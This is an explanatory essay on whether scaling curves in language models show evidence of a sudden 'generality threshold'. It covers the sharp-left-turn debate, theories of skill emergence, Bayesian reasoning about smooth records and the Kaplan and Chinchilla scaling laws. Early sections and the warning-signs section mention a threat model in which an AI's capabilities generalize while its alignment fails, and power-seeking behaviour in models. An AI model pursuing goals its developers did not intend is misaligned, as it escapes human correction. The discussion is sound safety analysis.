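# Scaling Curves, Emergent Abilities and the Evidence for a Generality Threshold in Language Models

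## The claimed threshold and the measures used to look for it

A generality threshold is a hypothetical level of ability past which an AI system would quickly become competent in many domains outside its training. Some AI safety researchers expect one, while others expect general competence to grow gradually, in trackable steps. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help examine the question because developers have built them at increasing scale for years, and researchers have plotted their errors and test scores against size, computing power and date.

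Average prediction error falls along smooth, regular curves as models grow, but some changes look abrupt. Researchers called abilities "emergent" when they were absent in smaller models and appeared without warning in larger ones. Neither a jump on one task nor a trend that merely speeds up is a generality threshold, which would have to appear as a jump across many domains at once.

### The sharp left turn

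The best-known version of the claim comes from Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He guesses that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for the tasks it does best. He calls this moment the sharp left turn. Capabilities would "leap forward", but alignment, the match between what the system pursues and what its developers intended, would fail to carry over. Safety researchers care about the scenario mostly because of alignment, while scaling data are evidence about capabilities.

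Soares argues that we should expect broad ability because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system that has absorbed enough of them can apply them almost anywhere. He compares this to systems sliding into a well, and says a system can do impressive things without sliding very far.

He says little about speed beyond the claim that capabilities "quickly improve" outside the training distribution. He gives no number of days or months, no model size, and no curve whose bend would mark the event. He distinguishes the turn from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites itself into a better AI, though he counts that as one possible route. He says a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might watching AI pass certain capability thresholds with no turn. But he only hopes to know those thresholds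 when he sees them, so others have no test to run. He concedes that this is awkward, since most of the advance warning he expects is evidence people already have.

Four years earlier, in a conversation quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Soares had been more specific about where to look. He said that different teams build AI in different ways, that each design has a fairly regular learning curve, and that some of those curves are very steep early on. He denied that his key point was about leaps in intelligence while a system learns. Sometimes, he said, a new system would pass the whole of human knowledge "in an afternoon" soon after coming online. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. He said nobody thought its learning curve had a break, but its designers had taken the earlier AlphaGo apart and rebuilt it into something that learned on a steeper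 curve. Katja Grace, who had recently written on takeoff speed, replied that she too usually meant one system doing much better than the last. She thought a break within a single training run mattered only if it produced that kind of gap.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues later separated the scenario's claims in a distillation that the AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page lists among the main posts. Their core claim about capabilities is that some AI system will perform well in new domains that its training did not target, without tuning for each domain. They treat two further claims as optional: that capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time, and that they do so in a discrete transition. They suggest that a rapid transition could come from an overhang, in which a system improves steadily at many skills but lacks one it needs to use them. When it gains that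 skill, the others become usable together.

A generality threshold requires both optional claims, or something close to them. If broad competence arrived one domain at a time over a decade, the core claim would be true, but there would be no threshold. The Forum's one-sentence definition of the sharp left turn does not mention speed.

Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the idea in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* presents recognizably the same idea without using the phrase "sharp left turn", and they answer the title question "Probably." They accept that some measures of AI progress have followed smooth curves but deny that this is reassuring, and they draw a comparison with nuclear fission. As uranium accumulates, the number of new neutrons per neutron rises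 smoothly, but the reaction goes from dying out to running away once that number passes one.

The fission case shows that a smooth input can have an abrupt result, but it gives no reason to think that general competence depends on a number of that kind. Their reason for thinking so is an analogy with human evolution, which scaling curves cannot check. They acknowledge that nobody knows where the thresholds lie. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or the field might need a new architecture and ten more years of science. Their candidates for the missing piece include long-term memory, continuous learning and the point at which AIs can build smarter AIs. The last of these is closer to self-improvement than the 2022 post was. They also write that their larger argument about superintelligence does not need thresholds, so by their own account, evidence against a threshold would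 weaken their case for urgency but not the rest of the book's argument.

### The case for continuous progress

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, set out the opposing expectation in 2018 and defended it in written discussions with Yudkowsky in 2021. He argues that before there is an incredibly powerful AI, there will be a very powerful one, and before that a weaker one that is already changing the world. As an economic test, he predicted that world output will complete a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Developers try to make their systems useful, he reasons, so if generality is very useful they will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it early, and it will first appear in weak systems. He still expected rapid change. Around the point where AI output matches human output in a domain, he expected AI systems to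 take roughly a year to become twice as impactful, while a believer in thresholds might expect weeks.

Yudkowsky replied that people can always find, in hindsight, some quantity that rose steadily, and that steady progress in a technology need not mean steady growth in what it can do to the world. Christiano complained that this view predicts extraordinary events at the end and nothing in particular beforehand. He asked whether curves of prediction error against model size should look distinctive when a model reaches the core of generality. Yudkowsky asked in return whether such curves had jumped with the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Christiano thought they had not, at least not by much. Yudkowsky then allowed that the decisive technology might begin with no big jump on existing tasks, and instead generalize to less popular tasks on which it scaled much faster.

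That last answer is the hardest part of the dispute to settle with data. If Yudkowsky is right about it, smooth curves on today's tests are weaker evidence than they seem, and Christiano can fairly ask what would count as evidence. *Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 post about the disagreement, attributes it to deep-seated intuitions that single observations barely change.

### What the curves measure

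A language model handles text as tokens, short chunks such as a common word or a piece of a longer one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, while an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to improve the predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes this process as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He argues that most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

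Loss is the average error of those predictions. Take a text of N tokens, note the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and compute

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Cross-entropy loss is measured here in nats, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so these two models have perplexities of 2 and 4, as if they were guessing among two or four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is therefore the same quantity as cross-entropy loss.

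Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. Researchers often prefer it to model size as a measure of scale because it also reflects the amount of training data. They usually plot it on a logarithmic axis, where each step is a tenfold increase.

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This can add a lot of ability that the pretraining loss doesn't measure, so researchers also need to test the finished model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into a single score for broad ability. The evaluation group METR instead reports a time horizon, which is how long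 a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so a long time horizon is weaker evidence of broad ability than a measure in hours might suggest.

Broad ability can improve even when pretraining loss does not. Vladimir Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this in reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining perplexity, ECI scores rose about half as fast over time as they did at the frontier of these models (52 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure carries over to the closed models of the leading laboratories. If it does, a chart of pretraining loss misses a large part of recent progress and could fail to show a jump in ability.

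### Three ways to be sudden

A claim that progress is sudden has to specify what progress is plotted against. Researchers can plot it against training steps by testing copies of one model saved during its training run. They can plot it against scale by comparing separately trained models, ideally with the same training recipe. Or they can plot existing models by release date. Calendar time is how people experience progress, but it is the messiest of the three axes because budgets, methods and release decisions all change over time.

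A curve can be smooth on one of these axes and abrupt on another. Suppose a benchmark score rises by five points for every tenfold increase in compute. If a company releases one model a year, each with ten times the compute of the last, the score rises five points a year. If a new data center then lets the company multiply compute by a thousand in one step, the score jumps fifteen points, but the plot against compute is still a straight line on a logarithmic scale. According to *Continuity Assumptions*, AlphaGo and AlphaZero are a real example, because the jump in playing strength looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort instead of dates. Conversely, a commenter on the post pointed out that if an AI began to improve itself on fixed hardware, its power would rise vertically on a plot against computing power but continuously over time.

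Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the loss of OpenAI's models by release date and found that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is a trend break, or change of slope, but a plot by date alone cannot show whether the models improved faster for a given amount of compute or OpenAI used more compute.

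People who expect a threshold also disagree about which axis it lies on. The Alignment Forum's definition places the turn within training, "as an AI trains". Soares, in 2018, compared successive systems. The 2025 supplement treats a simple increase in size as one possibility. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, ties the question to whether AIs can generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them, which sounds more like a change in the kind of system than a point on any scaling curve. A smooth result on one axis can therefore be strong evidence against one of these versions but little evidence against the others.

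*Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a true step, which has no intermediate stages, from a very steep curve. Comparing models of widely different sizes cannot show which one occurred. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, a gap of more than a hundredfold, so a transition that takes a three- or fourfold increase in size could fall anywhere within it. The post argues that the difference matters because a steep curve contains intermediate systems, which developers can study and at which they can stop. One commenter doubted that this helps much and imagined a new algorithm that trains from nothing to the level of a preschooler in 24 hours and to superintelligence in the next 24, with no break in the training curve. The reply was that sensible developers could still halt the run partway, which is true if they are watching closely and tracking the right measurements.

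The choice of vertical measure can also make progress look sudden. *ai can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* uses coding as its example. Programming skill rose gradually for years, but the post places the change from somewhat useful coding agents to ones that transformed the work in the nine months between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and its Opus 4.5 that November. These dates are a judgment about usefulness, and another programmer might choose different ones. The mechanism is still plausible, because an agent whose errors cascade is nearly worthless for long tasks, and a modest gain in reliability can change that. But this happened in only one domain, and developers had trained models heavily for it.

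## What a threshold would leave in the data

A smooth scaling curve is evidence against a generality threshold only if a threshold would have made the curve look different. Several theories of how neural networks acquire skills are precise enough to predict what a threshold would do to the curve. They disagree mainly about whether skills develop separately or depend on one another. This matters because abilities in many domains can only improve suddenly at the same time if something connects them.

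### Independent skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that everything a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact, or a procedure such as continuing a sequence of numbers. A network either has it or lacks it. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first, so a larger network simply gets further down the same list. Usefulness falls off along the list as a power law: the k-th quantum helps with a fraction of predictions

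p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ, the Riemann zeta function, makes the fractions add up to one. Suppose that learning a quantum cuts the loss from b to a on the predictions that need it. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of about

L_n = a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

This is a smooth power law, even though the network learned each ability in a jump. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the removable part of the loss falls as a power of model size with exponent α. The exponent for training data is smaller, α/(α+1), because a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn each quantum, and it takes more data to supply that many examples of the rare ones.

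The jumps are hard to see in the average loss. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open language models. At that value, the thousandth quantum helps with roughly one prediction in 22,000. If learning it saved two nats on each of those predictions, the average loss would fall by 0.00009 nats, too little to notice on a chart.

They also built a toy problem that satisfies the assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, and each was to determine whether three particular bits out of a hundred contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. The mechanism therefore works on data designed for it.

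The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about ten million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens draw on several quanta, though they concede that a gradual underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They had one run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. They also tried to find the quanta directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each one would change the smallest model's parameters. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with the predicted slope of −1.08.

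*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the theory to derive a joint scaling law for parameters and data. But according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory usually predicts that models improve too slowly with training steps, and a rival "Domino" model comes closer to published results on this point but fails on others.

If skills are independent, there is no generality threshold, because performance can jump on a single task but nothing makes it jump on unrelated tasks together. The same formula suggests what a threshold would look like if skills were not independent. Suppose a network acquired quanta 1,001 to 10,000 at once. At Pythia's exponent, the removable part of its loss would fall by 17 percent, an improvement that normally takes ten times as many parameters. Anyone fitting a scaling law would notice the drop. This calculation assumes that the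 new skills help predict ordinary text. A network could acquire many skills that rarely do, such as running a long experiment, and its loss would hardly change.

### Skills that depend on one another

Critics of the quantization model attack its independence assumption most. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the model leaves dependencies between skills largely unexplored, and Michaud and colleagues had themselves suggested that quanta might form a hierarchy. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites some evidence of dependence in language models. In that work, which used saved copies of models, the models learned component tasks before the tasks built from them.

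In the simplest kind of dependence, a task needs several abilities at once. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this in diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. The models learned to draw large or small circles and triangles in red or blue, from images that covered only some of the combinations. They learned shape and size early but blue later, because most of the training images were red. Around the fortieth pass through the data, they suddenly became able to draw small blue triangles, which differed in two features from anything they had trained on. The score for a drawing was the product of three probabilities, one for each feature, so the models' weakness at color had kept the whole score low.

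Okawa and colleagues capture the effect in a formula. If a model has a probability p of acquiring each ability in any time step, then the probability that it has all n abilities after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p = 0.01 and a task needs ten abilities, then after 100 steps the model has a 63 percent chance of having any given ability but only a 1 percent chance of being able to do the task. After 200 steps the figures are 87 and 24 percent, and after 400 steps they are 98 and 83 percent. The model goes from almost always failing the task to usually succeeding, even though it gains the abilities gradually.

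This could produce a shared threshold, because a lagging ability holds back every task that needs it, and those tasks can all improve together once the model acquires it. Krakovna and colleagues suggested such an overhang as the cause of a rapid transition. The formula also implies that complicated tasks follow simple ones quickly, and Okawa and colleagues write of an "explosion of capabilities". With p = 0.01, a task needing ten abilities reaches even odds after about 270 steps, one needing a hundred after about 495, and one needing a thousand after about 725. On a logarithmic axis, these three points span less than half the width of a tenfold increase in training.

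But the bunching comes from giving every ability the same p. With the very unequal frequencies of the quantization model, an ability a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long to learn, and a model can't do a task until it has learned the rarest ability the task needs. Tasks then spread out over several orders of magnitude again. The bunching therefore depends on how evenly matched the components of general competence are, and nobody has measured that. Okawa and colleagues also warn against applying their results directly to large models. With photographs of faces, the order of learning matched only partly.

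*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to describing a small-scale generality threshold, because its definition of emergence requires several tasks to improve at once. Under this definition, a capability is emergent only if performance on a task that needs it improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve this way at the same time, and the improvement tracks the model's learning of a structure in the data that these tasks share.

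One study trained a small transformer on an invented language with 900 entities, 18,000 properties, a grammar, and rules about which words could go together, much as in English a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The model had to write valid sentences, unscramble shuffled ones, and build sentences around given words. It learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, its performance at matching subjects, verbs and objects rose from near zero to perfect, and the loss dropped sharply. Performance on unscrambling and sentence-building jumped shortly afterwards. At around 10,000 steps, the model began to apply descriptive properties to entities it had never seen them with. Its accuracy on these rules rose to between 30 and 35 percent, compared with the 20 percent at most that memorization alone could have given.

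Several tasks jumped together here, for an identifiable reason, and the jump showed in the loss. This is good evidence that shared thresholds can exist within a domain. But all of the tasks came from one tiny language, and the model had trained on each of them, so the result is little evidence for or against a threshold shared by physics, law and programming.

To explain the last of these changes, Lubana and colleagues borrow a theory from physics called percolation. Picture every entity and every property as a dot, and draw a line between two dots whenever a training sentence pairs them. At first the lines form many small clusters. Past a critical number of lines, the clusters merge into one that spans much of the picture, and a model that can follow the connections can infer pairings it never saw. For E entities and K properties joined at random, the critical share of all possible lines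 is about

p_c = 1 / √(E × K)

With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, treated as one class, about 4,000 lines out of 16.2 million are enough.

Above the threshold, the large cluster grows from almost nothing, in proportion to how far the number of lines exceeds the critical value. A plot of its size would bend at the threshold without jumping. Researchers who look only for a jump could miss this kind of transition, so changes in slope matter too, although they have many other possible causes.

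The theory also predicts that the transition should be delayed in proportion to the square root of the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues found this pattern for the rules about descriptive properties. For unscrambling, however, the delay grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, and with twice as many entities the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for these larger exponents. Even in a language they had designed, they could predict when the model would acquire the shared structure but not when a task that relied on it would improve.

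Other theories arrange skills in levels. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), models learn advanced skills from concepts and more basic skills instead of directly from text, which produces a phase transition. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) uses the same hierarchy, with each skill requiring several from the level below. Transitions arise easily in these theories because they assume the prerequisites. They show that a hierarchy would be enough to produce a threshold, but they don't establish whether human knowledge is organized this way.

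Skills can also combine without any threshold. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that each piece of text requires a few skills drawn at random from a very large set. They measure a model's mistakes by its excess loss, which is its loss minus the unpredictability of language itself. They rely on published scaling laws in which a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves excess loss. If pieces of text are joined in pairs, a larger model with half the error rate fails on a pair about as often as the smaller model fails on a single piece. So if a model is competent at single skills, one ten times larger is at least as competent at pairs of skills, and one a hundred times larger is at least as competent at combinations of four.

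Their example uses 10,000 skills and a model that is good at them individually after training on ten billion tokens. A larger model trained on ten trillion tokens would be competent at most combinations of eight skills. There are about 10^32 such combinations, so its training data can have included only a tiny fraction of them. A model can therefore gain a huge range of abilities it was never trained on while improving gradually. Soares could be right that broad ability comes from lessons shared among many tasks, and progress might still show no sharp turn.

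Arora and Goyal prove their guarantees only for text from the same distribution as the training data, so the guarantees do not cover the new domains that the sharp left turn is about. They also cannot predict how fast errors fall in particular areas such as mathematics or code.

### A hundred tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, each of which a model fails below some threshold of training compute and passes above it. If the thresholds are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, every tenfold increase in compute adds 20 passed tasks. The total then rises in a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, even though each task switches abruptly from fail to pass.

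Suppose instead that 30 of the tasks share one threshold and the other 70 are spread evenly. Four of the tenfold steps then add 14 tasks each, and the step with the shared threshold adds 44. The difference is obvious without a statistical test. If thresholds fell independently and at random, the number per step would average 20 with a standard deviation of four, so 44 is six standard deviations above the average.

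A smaller shared group is much harder to detect. If only 10 tasks share a threshold, the step that contains it adds 28 and the others add 18. If all the thresholds were independent and random, at least one of the five steps would still reach 28 about one time in six. A delay also makes a shared threshold harder to detect. Suppose all 30 tasks depend on one newly learned structure, but half improve within the first tenfold step and the rest in the next. The steps then add 29, 29, 14, 14 and 14, which looks like a period of faster progress followed by a slowdown.

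The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. If the 30 that jump together are all arithmetic problems, the most likely cause is that the model learned arithmetic. Even 30 tasks from different subjects might jump together because they share an answer format that the model has learned to follow. A shared jump is evidence of a generality threshold only if the tasks have little in common apart from needing general competence, and it is stronger evidence if the developers had not trained the model for them.

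The table sets out what each hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Single-task curves | Simultaneous jumps in unrelated tasks | Transfer to untrained domains | Slope and level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | Smooth | Mostly gradual, though strict scoring can make them look abrupt | None | Grows little by little | Level rises steadily; slope changes only when inputs or methods do |
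| Independent thresholds | Smooth, as many tiny drops average out | Often abrupt, at different scales | No more than chance | Arrives one domain at a time | Same as with no threshold |
| One shared threshold within the range tested | A drop or bend if text rewards the new skills; otherwise smooth | Many turn abrupt at the same scale | Many | Arrives in many domains at once | A step in level, or a lasting bend if the change works like percolation |
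| A threshold on an axis not yet varied | Smooth so far | Either kind so far | None so far | Limited so far | Nothing unusual so far |

Researchers have mostly plotted loss and single-task curves, which do the least to distinguish the hypotheses. Smooth loss is consistent with every row, and an abrupt curve on one task is consistent with nearly every row. The middle columns are more useful, though a change of slope is ambiguous by itself because a larger budget or a better training method also produces one. The hypothesis in the bottom row predicts the same results as those without a threshold until someone varies the right factor.

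### How much a smooth record counts

A threshold might also lie at a scale that nobody has reached. A smooth record is still evidence against it, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose someone gives even odds that a generality threshold exists. If it does, they think it is equally likely to fall anywhere within ten orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers then cover the first five and find no jump. Without a threshold this was certain to happen, and with one it had a chance of one half. The probability of a threshold falls from 50 percent to

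(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

More generally, write π for the prior probability and f for the chance that a threshold, if there is one, would have shown itself by now. The new probability is

π(1 − f) / (π(1 − f) + 1 − π)

Everything depends on f, and people can reasonably disagree about it. In the table, each row changes one assumption of the example.

| Assumption changed | Probability that a threshold exists |
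|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Prior of 90 percent instead of 50 | 82% |
| Prior of 10 percent | 5% |
| Location: 80 percent likely to fall in the five orders already covered | 17% |
| Location: only 10 percent likely to fall there | 47% |
| Tests would notice a jump only half the time | 43% |
| Even odds that the threshold lies on an axis nobody has varied | 43% |

Someone who always expected the threshold near human-level ability can watch years of smooth progress and hardly change their mind, which is fair if they stated that expectation in advance. The 2025 supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book allows for anything from a model a few times larger to ten more years of science, a range so wide that no single stretch of smooth scaling could refute the prediction.

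The last row also affects where people should expect a threshold to be. At the start, a threshold on the compute axis and one on an unvaried axis each have a probability of 25 percent. After a smooth record, the unvaried axis accounts for two thirds of the remaining probability of a threshold. Such a record should make people somewhat less confident that a threshold exists, but those who still believe in one should expect it to come from something other than scale.

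The next step can also become riskier while the overall probability of a threshold falls. In the original example, each tenfold step starts with a 5 percent chance of containing the threshold. After five steps without one, the overall probability has fallen to one third, spread evenly over the five remaining steps, so the next step has a 6.7 percent chance. This increase depends on the even spread. If the early steps had been given more of the probability, the chance for the next step could have fallen instead.

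### Whether warning signs would show

A future threshold would be less worrying if people could see it coming. In the AI Alignment Forum post *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming* (2022), Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argue that this might be possible. They cite seven tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, on which accuracy rose sharply at a certain model size. On the same tasks, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer had been rising smoothly all along. Perez and Nanda propose tracking this probability for dangerous behaviors, such as power-seeking, in models that do not yet show them. After criticism, they narrowed their claim to say that the trend might show whether a behavior is coming, but not when.

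The main objection in the replies is that the post shows smooth curves only for tasks that later jumped, without comparing them to the curves of tasks that stayed flat. The curves can serve as a warning only if they differ between the two groups. Another commenter pointed to a case where the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together and diverged only when training compute passed about 10^22 operations. A rising probability of some alarming answer could therefore just mean that the model was getting better at producing coherent answers of any kind. For an ability such as hacking a computer's firmware, it also isn't obvious which text to score. One defender of the post suggested a fair test: hide the results of large models from forecasters and see whether they can predict the jumps from the results of small models.

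The theories above partly support Perez and Nanda. If abilities combine multiplicatively, each component improves before the task does, so someone who tests the components will have warning. In Lubana and colleagues' experiment, measures of grammar and word fit gave rough warning of the jumps on other tasks. But the researchers knew what to measure because they had created the language, and nobody has a similar list of what to measure for physics or politics. Some real internal transitions are also barely visible in the overall loss. One example is the formation of induction heads, which are small circuits that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in its text.

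*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reaches a similar conclusion. A capability may appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually, which gives researchers something to look for. Yet tests of a half-trained model's behavior offer only limited assurance about the finished model. Warning signs therefore probably exist in more cases than researchers know how to detect. Evidence of a generality threshold would be many of these smoother measures steepening at once in unrelated domains, which Perez and Nanda's seven tasks don't test.

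Adam Jermyn points out in *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* that if the first turn happens in a weak system, people can watch it and learn from it. He considers a first turn at around human level the most dangerous case.

### Learning that scaling curves leave out

Steven Byrnes gives a reason to think that the threshold lies on an axis researchers have not varied. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* he imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with paper and pens. They would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new training data. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning, and it requires the generation, selection and open-ended accumulation of ideas.

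Byrnes puts most weight on selection. A computer program can check a formal proof or tell who won a game of chess, so developers can train an AI on endless attempts in those areas. Economics, military strategy and running a business have no such checker. People make progress there partly by experiment and partly through what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. Discernment improves with practice and works in any subject, so he expects an AI with the full combination to gain ability across many domains.

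Byrnes accepted that language models already had some discernment, but he thought they lacked a way to accumulate it, at least in the versions publicly available when he wrote. A person who notices a mistaken belief can drop it for good, and a scientific community removes it from the next textbook. A language model can correct itself within one conversation, but the correction is lost afterwards unless developers train it into the model.

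If he is right, the usual scaling curves hold fixed the variable that matters, which is whether a model keeps learning by itself after its developers finish. The curves compare models that humans made larger or trained on more data, and none of those models did. He gives human history as an example of progress through continued learning. People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, so a plot of achievement against brain size at that time would have shown nothing remarkable about the species that later built nuclear weapons.

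Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* draws the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution. As Byrnes summarizes the argument, other animals pass on very little of what they learn, while humans pass on a great deal. Language models already absorb human knowledge in bulk, so on this argument they have no comparable leap left to make. Byrnes replies that this covers the generation and transmission of ideas but not selection or accumulation. The reply seems right, but Pope's point still weakens the analogy, because early humans had to build science from nothing, while an AI that begins to learn autonomously will start from everything humans have written down. Its first gains might therefore look modest by comparison.

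In support of his argument, Byrnes wrote that AI had not yet autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture, but AI systems have since proved several. This is weaker evidence against him than it might seem, because mathematics has proof checkers and so is one of the fields where he would expect AI to get furthest without general discernment. An equivalent result in economics or law would be a stronger challenge, though much harder to verify.

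Smooth scaling curves are not evidence for or against Byrnes's threshold, because his argument predicts the same curves as the view that there is no threshold. A direct test would plot ability against the time a system has spent working and learning without human correction, in fields that have no answer key. If there is a threshold of Byrnes's kind, ability should start rising faster in many of those fields at about the same time. Even then, the change might not look like a jump. Byrnes would bet that the transition would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and that a plot of ability by release date would be hard to tell from an ordinary acceleration of progress.

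## Loss curves across model sizes

In a scaling-law study, researchers train many models with the same network design and source of text, but vary the number of parameters, the amount of text or the amount of compute. They measure each model's loss on text kept out of training, plot it against scale with both axes logarithmic, and fit a curve. If the points fall on a straight line, the loss follows a power law, so every doubling of scale cuts it by the same percentage. The researchers can then extend the line to predict the loss of models that nobody has trained yet. A generality threshold might appear as a model whose loss is well below the line, or as a bend where the line becomes steeper.

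### The first fits

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found three power laws, each for the case where only one resource is scarce:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

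N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the compute, assuming developers allocate it as efficiently as possible. The constants N_c, D_c and C_c depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5 percent, and doubling the compute lowers it by about 3 percent. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, with no sign of a bend at the highest compute.

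Near the bottom, at around 10^15 operations, the plot has what Kaplan and colleagues call a "conspicuous lump", where the best models change from one layer to two. They left the one-layer models out of the fit. The lump may appear because induction heads, the pattern-continuing circuits mentioned earlier, need at least two layers. If so, a change in how a network works can be visible in its average loss, at least in tiny models.

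Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then showed that the efficient way to spend compute was different. Kaplan's team had recommended that, given ten times the compute, developers make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models and found that the two should grow equally. The earlier study had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the size of each update) for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was. As a test, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. They fitted this formula:

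L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E, about 1.69 nats, is an estimate of the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms are the added loss from finite model size and finite data. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94 nats, so further scaling could reduce it by only about 0.25 nats.

Both teams' curves fit their own data closely but extrapolate differently. At a loss of 2, doubling compute lowers the loss by 0.07 nats under Kaplan's law and by about 0.03 under Hoffmann's. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data and found that the fit behind Hoffmann's law was faulty. Their corrected exponents are about 0.35 and 0.37, with a loss floor of 1.82, and they agree better with Hoffmann's other two methods. The corrected fit still supports the advice to grow models and data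 together, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found robust.

### Where the fits bend

A formula's close fit within the range of the data is weak evidence that it will be accurate beyond it. *Skaling* (2026) compares formulas on large collections of training runs. On one collection, Hoffmann's formula explains 99.5 percent of the variance in loss, but its error far outside the fitted range is about three times its error inside. A rival formula, in which model size and data interact, is about as inaccurate at that distance when fitted to all the runs. When fitted to only a thin, L-shaped selection of runs, it has about one-sixth the error of Hoffmann's formula. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) concludes that such extrapolations are inherently uncertain and should come with a range instead of a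 single line.

Some of the reported bends are slowdowns. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that very large models improve more slowly than a power law predicts. They split the loss into three parts. One depends on how highly a model ranks the correct token among all possible tokens, and the other two depend on how it distributes probability over the ranks. Across 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size, only the ranking part reliably followed a power law. But on Wikipedia text, a power law fitted to all the models together explained only slightly more of the variance in the ranking part (86 percent) than in the whole loss (84 percent). The split also shows that a model can lower its loss by assigning better probabilities without changing how it ranks the tokens. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) describes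 another slowdown, in which further training helps less if the starting model has already been trained on a great deal of text.

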